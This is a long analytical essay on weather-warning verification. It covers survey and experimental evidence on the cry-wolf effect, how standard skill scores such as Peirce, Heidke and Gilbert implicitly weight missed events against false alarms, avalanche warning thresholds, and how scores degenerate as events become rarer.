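In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues telephoned 804 people after 17 tornadoes or tornado warnings between 2008 and 2010, usually within a month, and asked what they had done. They compared the answers with each county's false alarm ratio over three years. When the ratio was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that someone had taken any protective action were about 18% lower. For example, if 50% of people would otherwise have acted, 45% did. The odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing were about 39% lower.

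People did not seem to know that they were getting so many false alarms. When asked how frequent false alarms were in their area on a scale from 1 to 10, 65% answered 1 or 2, although the official false alarm ratio was over 50% in most of the areas. In the regression, the official ratio did not predict their answers, and their answers did not predict whether they took action. This makes it harder to believe that people notice false alarms and lose faith in warnings, although experience could change their behaviour without their being able to report it.

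The survey also has statistical problems. Only 11% of the sampled households responded. More seriously, there were only 17 places to compare, so the 804 respondents provide much less evidence about county ratios than their number suggests. The ratio also included the year of the event itself, so a county where the storm had just died out would have a higher ratio, and its residents would have had less reason to shelter. Trainor and colleagues urge significant caution about the result.

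Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found no such effect in a larger sample. They surveyed 4,162 people in 12 southeastern states through four online surveys in 2016. The average county false alarm ratio was about 87%, but people estimated it at 39%, and the actual and perceived ratios were almost uncorrelated. The actual ratio did not predict whether people said they had acted on a past warning. People who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to say they had acted, with odds about 8% higher for each 10-percentage-point increase in the perceived ratio.

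These surveys do not seem to have been too small to detect an effect. I calculated 95% confidence intervals from the published p-values. Within those intervals, a 10-point rise in the actual ratio lowers the odds of acting by at most about 3% in one pair of surveys and 6% in the other, compared with the 18% that Trainor and colleagues estimated.

The surveys differ in several ways that might account for this:

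- *Region.* Trainor and colleagues compared counties from Colorado to the Bronx, so differences between regions could look like an effect of false alarms. Lim and colleagues stayed within one region and controlled for the state. But ratios there were nearly all very high, and perhaps going from 80% to 90% matters less than going from 40% to 50%.
- *Memory.* Trainor and colleagues asked about a warning from the past few weeks. Lim and colleagues asked about a past tornado, which could have been years earlier, and people may remember acting more sensibly than they did.
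- *Definitions.* In the telephone survey, 41% defined a false alarm as a reasonable warning of something that then didn't happen, 35% as an unjustified warning, and 7% as a test or malfunction. Perceived ratios are hard to interpret if people are counting different things.

Official false-alarm ratios can differ from what people experience. The Weather Service counts a tornado warning as a hit if a tornado touches down anywhere in the warned area, but most people there will never see the tornado and may remember the warning as a false alarm.

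People's predictions of how they would respond are even less informative. In a survey by Lim and colleagues, 44% of respondents agreed that a false alarm would make them more critical of future warnings, but 58% agreed that it would make them more likely to listen and follow directions. They also reported more relief and gratitude after a false alarm, and no more anger.

Newer studies have not settled the matter. *Causal effects of perceived false alarm ratio on flood protective actions* compared residents of Chiba Prefecture in Japan who had thought false alarms were common with similar residents who had not. All 419 were under a heavy rain warning during a tropical storm in 2023, and the study found no significant difference in the protective actions the two groups took. The sample is small, and the study again measures perceived false alarms rather than actual ones.

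Phone records don't depend on people remembering what they did. In *Use of mobile phone data to measure behavioral response*, Elejalde, Naushirvanov and colleagues (2025) tracked 580,000 devices during the wildfires in Valparaíso, Chile, in February 2024. They found that connectivity fell by 80% within an hour and a half of the first evacuation alerts, and that later alerts had less effect. The weaker effect of later alerts isn't evidence of a cry-wolf effect, because the fire was real and many people had already left. But the same method could be used to compare places with and without recent false alarms.

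### Experiments with repeated warnings

Experimenters can choose the number of false alarms, so differences between regions are not a problem. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, had people decide each night whether to salt a town's roads, using a temperature forecast and advice from a computer. LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, gives detailed results for an experiment of this kind with 354 students. Salting cost $1,000 and failing to salt before a freeze cost $5,000, so the cost-loss ratio was 0.2. The computer recommended salting at one of four thresholds, and 18 of the 60 nights were freezing.

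| Threshold for advising salt | False alarm ratio | Freezes missed | Trust (1 to 6) | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 0 | 2.33 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 64% | 2 | 2.63 | 1.16 |
| 30% | 60% | 6 | 2.74 | 1.17 |
| 40% | 53% | 11 | 2.76 | 1.00 |

A compliance score of 1 means that people's decisions matched the advice no more often than those of people who never saw it. Trust rose as false alarms fell, but compliance was highest at an intermediate threshold. At the 10% threshold, people were partly right to disregard the advice, because salting at a 10% chance of frost wastes money when the cost-loss ratio is 0.2. At the 40% threshold, people probably learned from the missed freezes to salt without being told.

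These results explain why researchers cite this work on both sides of the question. Across all four thresholds, false alarms had a statistically significant effect on trust, compliance and decision quality. But among people who saw only the advice, raising the threshold from 20% to 30% had no significant effect on any of the three. That change is closer to what a weather service might consider, and it tripled the number of missed freezes.

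Telling people the probability of frost worked better. At the 20% threshold, the decisions of people who saw only the advice had an average expected cost of $1,050 a night, more than salting every night would cost. Those who also saw the probability averaged $991 and followed the advice more often. The participants were students playing for a few dollars, and families deciding whether to shelter may behave differently, but the result suggests that a weather service can reduce the harm from false alarms without issuing fewer warnings.

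Misses can also change how people respond to forecasts. Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* describes an online experiment by Hembach-Stunden and colleagues (2023), in which people received ten seasonal forecasts and could pay for protection. Those whose forecasts were prone to false alarms spent less on protection than those with more accurate forecasts, which left them exposed. Those whose forecasts were prone to misses no longer trusted forecasts of a safe season, so they spent more whether or not there was a warning and wasted money on protection they didn't need.

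### Two storms that never arrived

On 23 December 2025 the National Weather Service issued a high wind warning for the lowlands of western Washington State for the next day. Such a warning means sustained winds of at least 40 mph or gusts of at least 58 mph, and it does not include a probability. Most places had gusts of only about 30 mph, though one spot on Whidbey Island reached 59 mph.

In *The Windstorm That Never Came*, the Seattle meteorologist Cliff Mass (2025) called the warning a failure of communication. Of the major international forecasting centres, only the American one predicted a strong storm, and its model is generally less accurate than the European one. The Weather Service's own ensemble forecasts disagreed widely. Its official forecast for Seattle was at the very top of their range, which Mass argued was a gamble on an unlikely outcome. Earlier on Tuesday the Seattle office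 had published a graphic showing the uncertainty, but the warning replaced this with a categorical forecast.

Mass also argued that forecasters should issue a warning only when they are absolutely sure. This goes too far, because no one with a cost-loss ratio below 1 should wait for certainty. One reader, who advises a school hiking club, replied that they would prefer forecasters to overforecast when in doubt. The better criticism is that the Weather Service already had a milder product, the high wind watch, for storms that might not happen. If forecasters also use "warning" for unlikely storms, people can't tell which storms are likely.

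The alert in Washington, D.C., on 16 March 2026 was more disruptive. Forecasters predicted hail, tornadoes and hurricane-force gusts. Schools closed and airlines cancelled flights, but most of the city saw little more than rain. NPR's *Lessons from a bad weather forecast* (2026) mentions several fallen trees, a few flooded roads and power cuts in some suburbs. The meteorologist Matthew Cappucci called his own forecast horrible and apologised, saying that ten million people had been alerted to something that didn't really happen. Storms over the Carolinas had used up much of the warm air he expected to feed storms further north.

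Another meteorologist, Marshall Shepherd, wrote that level 4 or 5 threats are rare around Washington and that preparing for this one was "absolutely warranted". The Storm Prediction Center bases its five levels on the probability of severe weather within 25 miles of a point, and even at the highest level a given town has a substantial chance of seeing none. Shepherd is therefore right if the probabilities were reasonable given what forecasters knew on Sunday. Cappucci's explanation points to a possible error in the forecast, but one quiet Monday isn't enough evidence that the probabilities were wrong.

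Mass has the stronger case because he points to evidence that was available before the storm. Neither episode shows that people became less willing to heed warnings, since that would require comparing how they responded to warnings before and after each episode.

### How much should the weight of a false alarm rise?

A small extension of the cost-loss model gives a rough answer. Suppose that a share ρ of people act on each warning. Over a period with a hits and b false alarms, the warnings save each person an average of

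ρ[a(L − C) − bC]

compared with having no warnings. An extra false alarm reduces this saving directly, because people pay C for nothing. It also raises the false alarm ratio, which lowers ρ for every other warning. An extra hit does the opposite.

Let k be the number of false alarms that one miss is worth in the ordinary model, (L − C)/C, and let φ be the false alarm ratio. Let e be the percentage by which the response falls when the ratio rises by one percentage point. One miss is then worth

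(k + eφV)/(1 + e(1 − φ)V) false alarms, where V = (1 − φ)k − φ.

If half of people act on warnings, the estimate from Trainor and colleagues implies that e is about 1. With a false alarm ratio of 75%, the results are:

| Cost-loss ratio | No cry-wolf effect | e = 1 | e = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 7.4 | 6.4 |
| 0.05 | 19 | 11 | 8.3 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 17 | 10 |
| 0 | no limit | 19 | 11 |

A cry-wolf effect therefore matters most where protection costs little compared with the loss. It hardly changes the weights for someone with a cost-loss ratio of 0.1, but makes accepting 99 false alarms to avoid one miss difficult to justify. The last row applies to someone who cares only about casualties. That person should still limit false alarms, as Simmons and Sutter concluded, but should accept quite a lot of them.

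If Lim and colleagues are right, the column with no cry-wolf effect is closer to the truth. The evidence seems too weak to choose between the columns with much confidence, but I would not expect an effect as large as e = 2, because the larger surveys found little effect.

The direct cost of a false alarm may also be larger than it looks. *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings* estimates that Americans spent 234 million person-hours a year under tornado warnings between 1996 and 2004, and values that time at $2.7 billion a year. If three quarters of the warnings were false, false alarms accounted for about $2 billion of this, or less if some people carried on as normal. Evacuations cost more. In *Should We Flee?*, Kaplan (2026) found that American counties under hurricane evacuation orders had fewer deaths than similar counties without them, but also lower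 incomes and employment into the second year after the storm. These costs belong in C even if false alarms don't make people ignore later warnings.

None of these studies measures how people respond to warnings of a catastrophe they have never experienced. The closest case is Carnation, Washington, a town below a dam whose failure could send a 30-foot wave through it. Faulty equipment and human error set off eight false alarms there in four years. Nautilus reports that the mayor drove to the evacuation site each time and found nobody else coming. But malfunctions may damage trust more than reasonable forecasts that don't come true, because a malfunction gives people no reason to think the danger was ever real.

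The cry-wolf effect is a reason to choose the threshold for a siren carefully, but not a reason for forecasters to lower the probabilities they publish, because a forecast of a 5% chance of a flood is not a false alarm if the river stays low.

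## Which skill scores penalise a missed rare event most?

Most verifiers who rank forecasters with a single number use a standard skill score, which implies a weight for misses that they never chose. On Finley's tornado table, a miss lowers the Heidke score about as much as four false alarms do, and the Peirce score about as much as 54 do.

### Five scores and the weights they imply

Several of these scores come from the argument over Finley's forecasts. Beh (2024) points out in *Looking Into the i of the Storm* that the people involved also anticipated much of what Francis Galton and Karl Pearson later worked out about such tables. As before, a stands for hits, b for false alarms, c for misses and d for correct rejections.

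| Score | Formula | Finley | False alarms per miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gilbert | a/(a + b + c) | 0.228 | 4.4 |
| Heidke | 2(ad − bc)/[(a + b)(b + d) + (a + c)(c + d)] | 0.355 | 4.3 |
| Peirce | a/(a + c) − b/(b + d) | 0.523 | 54 |
| Clayton | a/(a + b) − c/(c + d) | 0.271 | 2.7 |
| F-beta, with β = 1 | 2a/(2a + b + c) | 0.371 | 4.4 |
| F-beta, with β = 2 | 5a/(5a + b + 4c) | 0.461 | 9.9 |

The last column shows roughly how many extra false alarms would lower Finley's score as much as turning one of his hits into a miss. Each comparison uses the same 51 occasions with a tornado and 2,752 without.

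The table uses the simpler of Gilbert's two scores, which is hits as a share of all occasions when a tornado was either forecast or observed. Later meteorologists reinvented it, and Stephenson traces the name "threat score" to 1949 and "critical success index" to 1975. Gilbert's other score, which corrects for chance and gave Finley 0.216, equals H/(2 − H), where H is the Heidke score, so it always ranks forecasters in the same order as the Heidke score does.

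Under the simple Gilbert score, the weight of a miss depends on how good the forecaster is. Turning a hit into a miss lowers Finley's score from 28/123 to 27/123, while an extra false alarm lowers it only to 28/124. The weight of a miss, measured in false alarms, is about 1 divided by the score. It is 4.4 for Finley and falls towards 1 as forecasts approach perfection, as it also does under the Heidke score.

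The Heidke score measures a forecaster's accuracy relative to that of someone who makes the same number of tornado forecasts at random. The mathematician Myrick Doolittle published it in 1888, before Heidke did in 1926, but as Murphy recounts, Doolittle denied that it had any scientific value. He thought it was worthless to average successes at two tasks as different as predicting tornadoes and predicting none, and that removing the successes due to chance only made this harder to see.

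The F-beta score is mainly used in machine learning and information retrieval, where β = 1 is the usual choice. Its general formula is

(1 + β²)a/[(1 + β²)a + b + β²c].

Users can raise β to give misses more weight. With β = 2, each miss adds four times as much to the denominator as a false alarm. But turning a hit into a miss also reduces the numerator, so on Finley's table it lowers the score about as much as ten extra false alarms. To match the weight the Peirce score gives misses on that table, β would have to be about 5.3.

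The Peirce score is the hit rate minus the false alarm rate. The logician Charles Sanders Peirce derived it in *The numerical measure of the success of predictions* (1884) by imagining that an infallible prophet makes a share i of the forecasts and someone ignorant of the future makes the rest. If the ignorant forecaster predicts a tornado a share g of the time, then

H = i + (1 − i)g and F = (1 − i)g, so H − F = i.

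Finley's results are what we would expect if a forecaster who is always right had made 52% of the forecasts, and someone guessing at random, who predicted a tornado 5.5% of the time, had made the other 48%.

### Ebert and Milne's case for the Peirce score

Ebert and Milne argue for using the Peirce score to judge forecasts of rare and severe events. They set three requirements for a measure of skill at such forecasts, and find that the Peirce score is the only one in the literature that meets all three.

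Ebert and Milne first ask that a score correct for chance. The Peirce, Heidke and Clayton scores are all zero for random guessing, however often the guesser predicts the event. The simple Gilbert score and the F-beta score give guessing no fixed value. Someone who predicted avalanches every day in a part of Scotland where they occur on 20% of days would need no skill to get a Gilbert score of 0.20, which is nearly as high as Finley's. They accept the Gilbert and F-beta scores only when the number of correct rejections is unknown or cannot be defined.

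They also require that a score judge forecasts against events, rather than the reverse. They borrow an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, in which a man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the man's basket doesn't match his own list, he should change its contents, but if it doesn't match the detective's list, the detective should change the list. A forecaster is like the detective, and has to fit the forecasts to the weather.

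The Peirce score meets this requirement because it measures the share of events and the share of non-events that the forecaster predicted. The Clayton score takes the forecasts as given and measures the share that came true. Peirce's reasoning starts from an omniscient prophet, and Doolittle observed in 1885 that starting instead from an omnipotent djinn who makes the weather fit the predictions would lead to the Clayton score.

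Ebert and Milne call the Heidke score incoherent on this point. Finley made about 52.4 more correct forecasts, counting hits and correct rejections, than he would have made by chance. The Heidke score divides this by 147.4, the gain over chance he would have made by being right all 2,803 times. But that chance figure is calculated for someone who predicts 100 tornadoes, who can't be right every time when there are only 51. The Peirce score divides 52.4 by 100.1, the gain over chance of a perfect forecaster, who would have predicted exactly 51.

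This explains why the Peirce score is a neater measure, but it is a weaker reason to ignore the share of warnings that come true. A forecaster can raise that share by issuing fewer doubtful warnings, even if the weather stays the same. A family deciding whether to go down to the cellar needs to know how often a warning is followed by a tornado. Ebert and Milne would not use this share even to break ties between equally skilful forecasts, and recommend using accuracy instead.

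### Two forecasts with the same accuracy

Their last requirement is that misses count for more than false alarms. To motivate it, they compare two invented forecasts, A and B, with the same numbers of hits and correct rejections but opposite errors. The last column of the table adds a third forecast, which has the same errors as A but covers the same events as B.

| | A | B | A's errors on B's events |
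|---|---|---|---|
| Hits | 5 | 5 | 9 |
| False alarms | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Misses | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Correct rejections | 500 | 500 | 496 |
| Accuracy | 98.8% | 98.8% | 98.8% |
| Peirce score | 0.823 | 0.498 | 0.890 |
| Heidke score | 0.619 | 0.619 | 0.744 |
| Clayton score | 0.498 | 0.823 | 0.641 |

Ebert and Milne consider A more skilful because it misses only one event, while B misses five. A also has the higher Peirce score. The two have the same Heidke score, because swapping the numbers of misses and false alarms doesn't change it, and B has the higher Clayton score.

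However, A's period had six events and B's had ten, so their scores don't show how the two kinds of error compare on the same events. The third forecast allows that comparison, and the Heidke score is higher for one miss and five false alarms (0.744) than for five misses and one false alarm (0.619). Ebert and Milne prove that, when events are rare, an extra miss always lowers the Heidke score by more than an extra false alarm, and they credit the score with giving forecasters the right incentive.

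The Clayton score still ranks B higher when the events are the same, so the complaint about it holds in this example. It does not hold on Finley's table, where false alarms far outnumber hits and turning a hit into a miss lowers the Clayton score more than adding a false alarm does.

The Heidke and Peirce scores therefore both penalise misses more heavily than false alarms when events are rare. They differ in how much more, and it isn't obvious that the heavier penalty is the right one.

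### A weight that comes from rarity

Ebert and Milne rewrite the Peirce score as

1 − c/(a + c) − b/(b + d).

A perfect forecaster scores 1. On Finley's table, each miss lowers the score by 1/51 and each false alarm lowers it by 1/2,752, so one miss counts as much as 2,752/51 ≈ 54 false alarms. In general, one miss counts as much as (1 − s)/s false alarms, where s is the event's base rate.

In the cost-loss model, one miss is as bad as (1 − r)/r false alarms for a user with cost-loss ratio r. The Peirce score counts one miss as (1 − s)/s false alarms, where s is the base rate. These weights are equal when r = s, so the Peirce score matches the relative economic value of the forecasts for that user.

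For Finley's forecasts, this user has a cost-loss ratio of 0.018. That is within the range Richardson collected, but only by coincidence, because the Peirce score does not depend on what a tornado destroys or what it costs to shelter. A harmless event that happened on 1.8% of occasions would get the same weight.

The weight given to a miss also changes even when the damage it causes stays the same. In Finley's results, as Murphy reports them, one miss counts as much as 58 false alarms in March, 66 in April and 39 for the eight-hour forecasts in May, because tornadoes were more frequent in some of these periods than others. A verifier could double the weight by including enough winter days on which nobody expected a tornado.

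For common events the weighting is reversed. Suppose dangerous heat occurs on 80% of summer days in some city. Under the Peirce score, a miss then counts a quarter as much as a false alarm, although it may be just as deadly as a miss in a cooler city. Ebert and Milne concede that this would be a liability, and restrict their claim to events that are both rare and severe. This restriction avoids the wrong answer for common events, but it shows that the score does not depend on severity.

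### How much overforecasting does it reward?

A forecaster maximises the Peirce score by warning whenever the chance of the event is greater than the base rate, because the expected gain from a hit is then larger than the expected loss from a false alarm. For Finley's tornado forecasts, that threshold is 1.8%.

Suppose that Finley had issued 1,000 more warnings and caught 20 of the 23 tornadoes he missed.

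| | Actual forecasts | With 1,000 more warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 28 | 48 |
| False alarms | 72 | 1,052 |
| Misses | 23 | 3 |
| Gilbert score | 0.228 | 0.044 |
| Heidke score | 0.355 | 0.050 |
| Peirce score | 0.523 | 0.559 |

His Peirce score would have risen, though about 96% of his warnings would have been false. The Gilbert and Heidke scores would have collapsed.

Ebert and Milne accept that the Peirce score encourages more overforecasting than the Heidke score. They prove that, for rare events and forecasts better than chance, the Peirce score is higher than the Heidke score exactly when false alarms outnumber misses. They regard this as a feature of the score that comes with penalising misses more heavily. They treat how much overforecasting is too much as a separate question, which depends on the kind of event and on how false alarms affect people's decisions and their trust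 in forecasters.

Maximising the Peirce score means accepting up to (1 − s)/s false alarms for each extra hit, where s is the base rate. If the right number of false alarms per hit depends on the event and on people's trust in warnings, this ratio will match it only by chance, because it depends only on the base rate.

Ebert and Milne also say that they are measuring quality, not value, in Murphy's sense of those words. This defence would be stronger if they had asked only for a correction for chance and a standard based on events. But they also weight misses more heavily because misses have worse consequences, and how much worse is a question about value.

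### Peirce's formula for profit

Peirce did not expect his skill score to settle what forecasts were worth. In the same paper he gave a second formula, for the average profit per forecast. In the notation used here, it is

(p × a − l × b)/n,

where p is the profit from a hit and l is the loss from a false alarm. Murphy thinks it was quite possibly the first mathematical treatment of the economic value of weather forecasts.

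This formula makes the weights explicit. In the cost-loss model p is L − C and l is C, so p/l is the number of false alarms that are as bad as one miss. Finley's actual forecasts make a profit if p/l is above about 2.6. The 1,000 extra warnings bring 20 more hits and 980 more false alarms, so they are worthwhile only if p is more than 49 times l. They might suit a town where people can shelter easily and tornadoes often kill, but probably not a factory that has to stop production for every warning.

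The Peirce skill score is the special case in which p = 1/s and l = 1/(1 − s), so it is a profit formula in which the frequency of the event determines p and l.

Doctors now use Peirce's profit formula to evaluate medical tests. Dividing it by p gives the *net benefit*,

a/n − (l/p) × (b/n).

*Decision curve analysis revisited* explains that a doctor who values a correct treatment at p and an unnecessary one at −l should treat patients whose chance of disease is above l/(l + p). This threshold is the cost-loss ratio. In 2006, Andrew Vickers and colleagues introduced *decision curves*, which plot net benefit against the threshold. *Optimizing Clinical Decision Making with Decision Curve Analysis* reports that a search for the method in the medical database PubMed returned more than 3,400 results for 2022.

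One rarely needs exact values of p and l to choose between two forecasts. For the extra tornado warnings, it is enough to know whether a hit is worth more or less than 49 false alarms. The usual objection to formulas that use p and l is that nobody knows them, and *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning during breast irradiation* holds that they are unknown in most applications and impossible to measure. But someone who uses a skill score for that reason is still applying a ratio between p and l, without seeing what it is.

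### Choosing a threshold for avalanche warnings

The choice of score can also change which warnings people receive. In *Verification of nearest-neighbours interpretations in avalanche forecasting* (2004), Heierli, Purves and colleagues tested a method that finds the ten past days with snow and weather most like today's and counts how many had avalanches. The forecaster warns of an avalanche if the count reaches a threshold. A lower threshold gives more hits and more false alarms.

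They applied it to avalanche records from the Swiss canton of Valais and from Lochaber in Scotland. Forecasters in Valais use the method to decide whether to close roads and railways or evacuate houses, and they record only large avalanches that could reach any of these. Forecasters in Lochaber use it to advise mountaineers, whom even a small avalanche can bury.

| | Valais | Lochaber |
|---|---|---|
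| Winters | 6 | 12 |
| Days | 1,048 | 1,284 |
| Days with avalanches | 78 | 253 |
| Base rate | 7% | 20% |
| False alarms per miss under the Peirce score | 12 | 4 |
| Best threshold by the Peirce score | 2 | 3 |
| Best threshold by the Heidke score | 3 | 5 |

A Scottish forecaster who follows the Peirce score would therefore warn when three of the ten similar days had avalanches, while one who follows the Heidke score would wait for five. Accuracy is a worse guide than either score. In Valais, no more than about 30% of warnings were correct at any threshold, so the most accurate policy would have been never to warn.

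Ebert and Milne take these results as a reason to use the Peirce score to choose the threshold. In the Swiss records, the score falls steeply once the threshold goes above 2. In the Scottish records, it falls slowly at first as the threshold rises above 3, so the case for setting it at exactly 3 is weaker.

The weights are also hard to defend as judgements about avalanches. The Peirce score treats a miss in Valais as three times as serious, relative to a false alarm, as a miss in Lochaber, only because Lochaber has more avalanche days. It takes no account of the consequences of either error. An avalanche on a road or a village in Valais can kill many people, which may justify giving misses more weight there. But closing a railway or evacuating a village also costs far more than persuading a climber in Lochaber to pick another route, which is a reason to give misses in Valais less weight.

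Heierli and colleagues recommend choosing the threshold case by case, according to people's attitudes to risk and the consequences of misses and false alarms. This seems better than choosing the threshold that maximises any of the scores. A road authority could use Peirce's profit formula with its own estimates of the cost of a closure and the harm from an avalanche on an open road.

### How the forecast area changes the score

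The base rate depends on the size of the area each forecast covers. Any single slope rarely has an avalanche on a given day, but a whole mountain range may have one on most days in winter. Ebert and Milne call this the *scope challenge*. A forecast for a large area is less informative, while a forecast for a small area concerns a rarer event and usually comes with more overforecasting.

Murphy describes how, in 1887, a critic named Curtis scored Finley's tornado forecasts for June 1885 district by district and got a simple Gilbert score of 0.21. When Curtis also counted adjacent districts in both the forecasts and the observations, in case the districts were too small, the same forecasts scored 0.40. Curtis concluded that fixed districts were unsuitable and suggested that forecasters instead place a movable rectangle of about 400 by 600 miles over the area where they expected tornadoes. Another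 critic, Hazen, wanted to give partial credit according to how far away the tornado was.

The size of the area being scored has an especially strong effect on the weights in the Peirce score. If ten districts each have an independent 2% chance of a tornado on a given day and the verifier scores them separately, one miss counts as much as 49 false alarms. The chance of a tornado in at least one district is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%, so if the verifier scores all ten as a single region, a miss counts as much as about 4.5 false alarms.

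This change in weight may be justified, because a warning for the whole region sends ten times as many people to shelter, although the tornado will probably hit only one district. Suppose the cost-loss ratio in each district is 0.02. A regional warning costs ten times as much as a district warning, but the average loss on days with a tornado is only about 9% higher, because two districts are seldom hit on the same day. The region's cost-loss ratio is therefore about 0.18, the same as its base rate. If the Peirce score weights misses and false alarms correctly for a district, it also does so for the region, as long as the cost of a warning is proportional to the number of people it covers.

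So the Peirce score adjusts sensibly for area, though not for season. But the adjustment can't correct a weight that was already wrong. If tornadoes in these districts did ten times as much damage, the correct weight would be about ten times higher at either scale, but the Peirce score would not change.

Avalanche services usually forecast for regions of at least 100 square kilometres, while a skier wants to know about one slope. Ebert and Milne quote Statham and colleagues (2018), who note that a 1% chance of an avalanche on a single slope could count as likely, while a 10% chance somewhere in a region could count as unlikely. This is one reason services tend to publish a danger level from one to five instead of a probability. People want forecasts for a particular place, time and type of avalanche, but each of these restrictions lowers the base rate and makes the forecasts less reliable,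 which Heierli and colleagues call a serious dilemma.

The best area for verification is usually the one that a single decision covers. At Rogers Pass in Canada, more than 130 avalanche paths threaten a 40-kilometre stretch of the Trans-Canada Highway. If each path had an independent 0.1% chance of an avalanche per day, scoring the paths separately would make one miss worth 999 false alarms, while scoring the road as a whole would make it worth about seven. The road's managers can't close the highway for one path and leave it open for the others, so only the second figure corresponds to a choice they face.

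## What happens to the scores as events become rarer?

Verifiers often score the same forecasts at several thresholds, such as 1 mm, 10 mm and 50 mm of rain. As the threshold rises and the event gets rarer, accuracy approaches 1 and most skill scores approach 0, whether the forecasters are good or bad. Statisticians call this *degeneration*, and since 2008 they have designed several scores that avoid it. These make it easier to compare forecasts at different thresholds, but they don't determine how many false alarms are as bad as one miss.

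### Hits vanish faster than events

Suppose a forecaster predicts 8 mm of rain and 12 mm falls. The forecast is a hit if the event is "more than 5 mm" and a miss if it is "more than 10 mm". As the threshold rises, the number of hits usually falls faster than the number of events, so the hit rate falls.

Ferro (2007), in *Verification for deterministic forecasts of rare, binary events*, describes this with a model from extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with very large and very small values. If a forecaster issues exactly as many warnings as there are events, then for small base rates s the hit rate is roughly

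H = κs^δ.

κ sets the level of the hit rate, and δ sets how quickly it falls. Perfect forecasts have δ = 0 and κ = 1. Random forecasts have δ = 1, because someone who warns at random on 1% of occasions catches 1% of events. Real forecasts usually lie in between. In theory the hit rate could level off above zero, but Stephenson, Casati and colleagues say in *The extreme dependency score* (2008) that nobody has documented a weather forecasting system that does this.

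The next table shows two imaginary systems that each make a million forecasts at each of four thresholds. Both have κ = 1. The strong system has δ = 0.25 and the weak one has δ = 0.5.

| Base rate | System | Hits | False alarms | Misses | Correct rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | strong | 56,234 | 43,766 | 43,766 | 856,234 |
| | weak | 31,623 | 68,377 | 68,377 | 831,623 |
| 1% | strong | 3,162 | 6,838 | 6,838 | 983,162 |
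| | weak | 1,000 | 9,000 | 9,000 | 981,000 |
| 0.1% | strong | 178 | 822 | 822 | 998,178 |
| | weak | 32 | 968 | 968 | 998,032 |
| 0.01% | strong | 10 | 90 | 90 | 999,810 |
| | weak | 1 | 99 | 99 | 999,801 |

These tables give the following scores, with the strong system first in each pair. The odds ratio is ad/bc.

| Base rate | Accuracy | Peirce score | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91.2%, 86.3% | 0.51, 0.24 | 25, 5.6 |
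| 1% | 98.6%, 98.2% | 0.31, 0.09 | 66, 12 |
| 0.1% | 99.84%, 99.81% | 0.18, 0.03 | 263, 34 |
| 0.01% | 99.982%, 99.980% | 0.10, 0.01 | 1,234, 102 |

At a base rate of 10%, the strong system is about five percentage points more accurate. At 0.01%, the gap in accuracy is only 0.002 percentage points, although the strong system catches ten times as many events. The gap in the Peirce score shrinks from 0.27 to 0.09. The Heidke score equals the Peirce score here because there are as many warnings as events. Both of Gilbert's scores also fall towards zero.

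The odds ratio rises instead, which makes rarer events look easier to forecast. In the model, the same decline in the hit rate can produce both this rise and a fall in the Peirce score. Stephenson and colleagues discuss an earlier study of rainfall forecasts that found both trends as the rain got heavier. Its researchers dismissed the fall as an artefact and took the rise as a sign that heavy rain has clearer precursors, rather than attributing both to a declining hit rate.

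Degeneration does not change which system ranks higher at a given threshold. When there are as many warnings as events, the number of hits determines the rest of the table, so any score that improves with more hits will rank the strong system first. However, someone who sees Peirce scores of 0.10 and 0.01 may wrongly conclude that neither system is any good, or that a system which scored 0.51 for moderate rain is much worse at heavy rain than it should be.

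### The extreme dependency score

Stephenson and colleagues tested these ideas on rain at Eskdalemuir, an observatory in southern Scotland. They compared 6,266 six-hour rainfall totals from 1998 to 2003 with forecasts from the Met Office, the British weather service, for the nearest point on its model's grid. They also scored persistence forecasts, based on the previous six hours, and random forecasts.

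Events and warnings were both defined by rank so that there were equal numbers of each. For a base rate of 10%, for example, an event was one of the wettest 10% of periods, which had more than about 5 mm of rain, and a warning was one of the wettest 10% of forecasts. Adjusting forecasts this way is called *recalibration*.

Accuracy approached 1 for all three methods and hardly distinguished them above 10 mm. The Peirce score and Gilbert's chance-corrected score fell towards zero, but the Met Office still scored higher than persistence, and persistence higher than chance.

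Stephenson and colleagues proposed measuring how fast the hit rate falls. Their *extreme dependency score* is

EDS = 2 ln[(a + c)/n]/ln(a/n) − 1.

As events become rarer, the score approaches (1 − δ)/(1 + δ). It is 1 for perfect forecasts and 0 for recalibrated random forecasts. The imaginary systems above score 0.60 and 0.33 at all four base rates.

At Eskdalemuir, the score settled at about 0.65 for the Met Office and 0.35 for persistence at thresholds below 5 mm, corresponding to δ = 0.21 and 0.48. When an event becomes ten times rarer, the hit rate therefore falls by about 38% for the Met Office, 67% for persistence and 90% for random forecasts. Stephenson and colleagues suggest that the forecasts have this skill because heavy rain often comes from storms that models can predict, while light rain often falls almost at random.

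The EDS formula contains only hits, events and the total number of forecasts. False alarms don't affect it, so a forecaster can raise the score by warning more often. Finley's tornado forecasts have an EDS of 0.74. If he had issued 1,000 more warnings and caught 20 more tornadoes, as in the earlier example, his score would have been 0.97. If he had predicted a tornado in every district every time, it would have been the maximum of 1.

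*Extremal Dependence Indices* (Ferro and Stephenson, 2011) shows that a forecaster who wants the best expected EDS should always forecast the event, however unlikely it is. Recalibration prevents this by holding the number of warnings fixed. Stephenson and colleagues had already advised verifiers to report the ratio of warnings to events alongside the score.

The EDS also changes with the base rate, even when the forecasts get no better or worse. In an example from Ferro and Stephenson, the hit rate is 55% and the false alarm rate is 5% in two periods, but the event happens on 10% of occasions in the first and 30% in the second. The EDS falls from 0.59 to 0.34. They compare this to a medical test, whose chance of detecting a disease in someone who has it should not depend on how many people catch the disease that year.

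Base-rate dependence is a different problem from degeneration. The hit rate does not depend on the base rate, in the sense that having more tornadoes of the same kind doesn't change the share that the forecaster predicts. But it still falls when the verifier raises the threshold for what counts as an event, because the forecaster is then trying to predict a different and usually harder event.

### The extremal dependence indices

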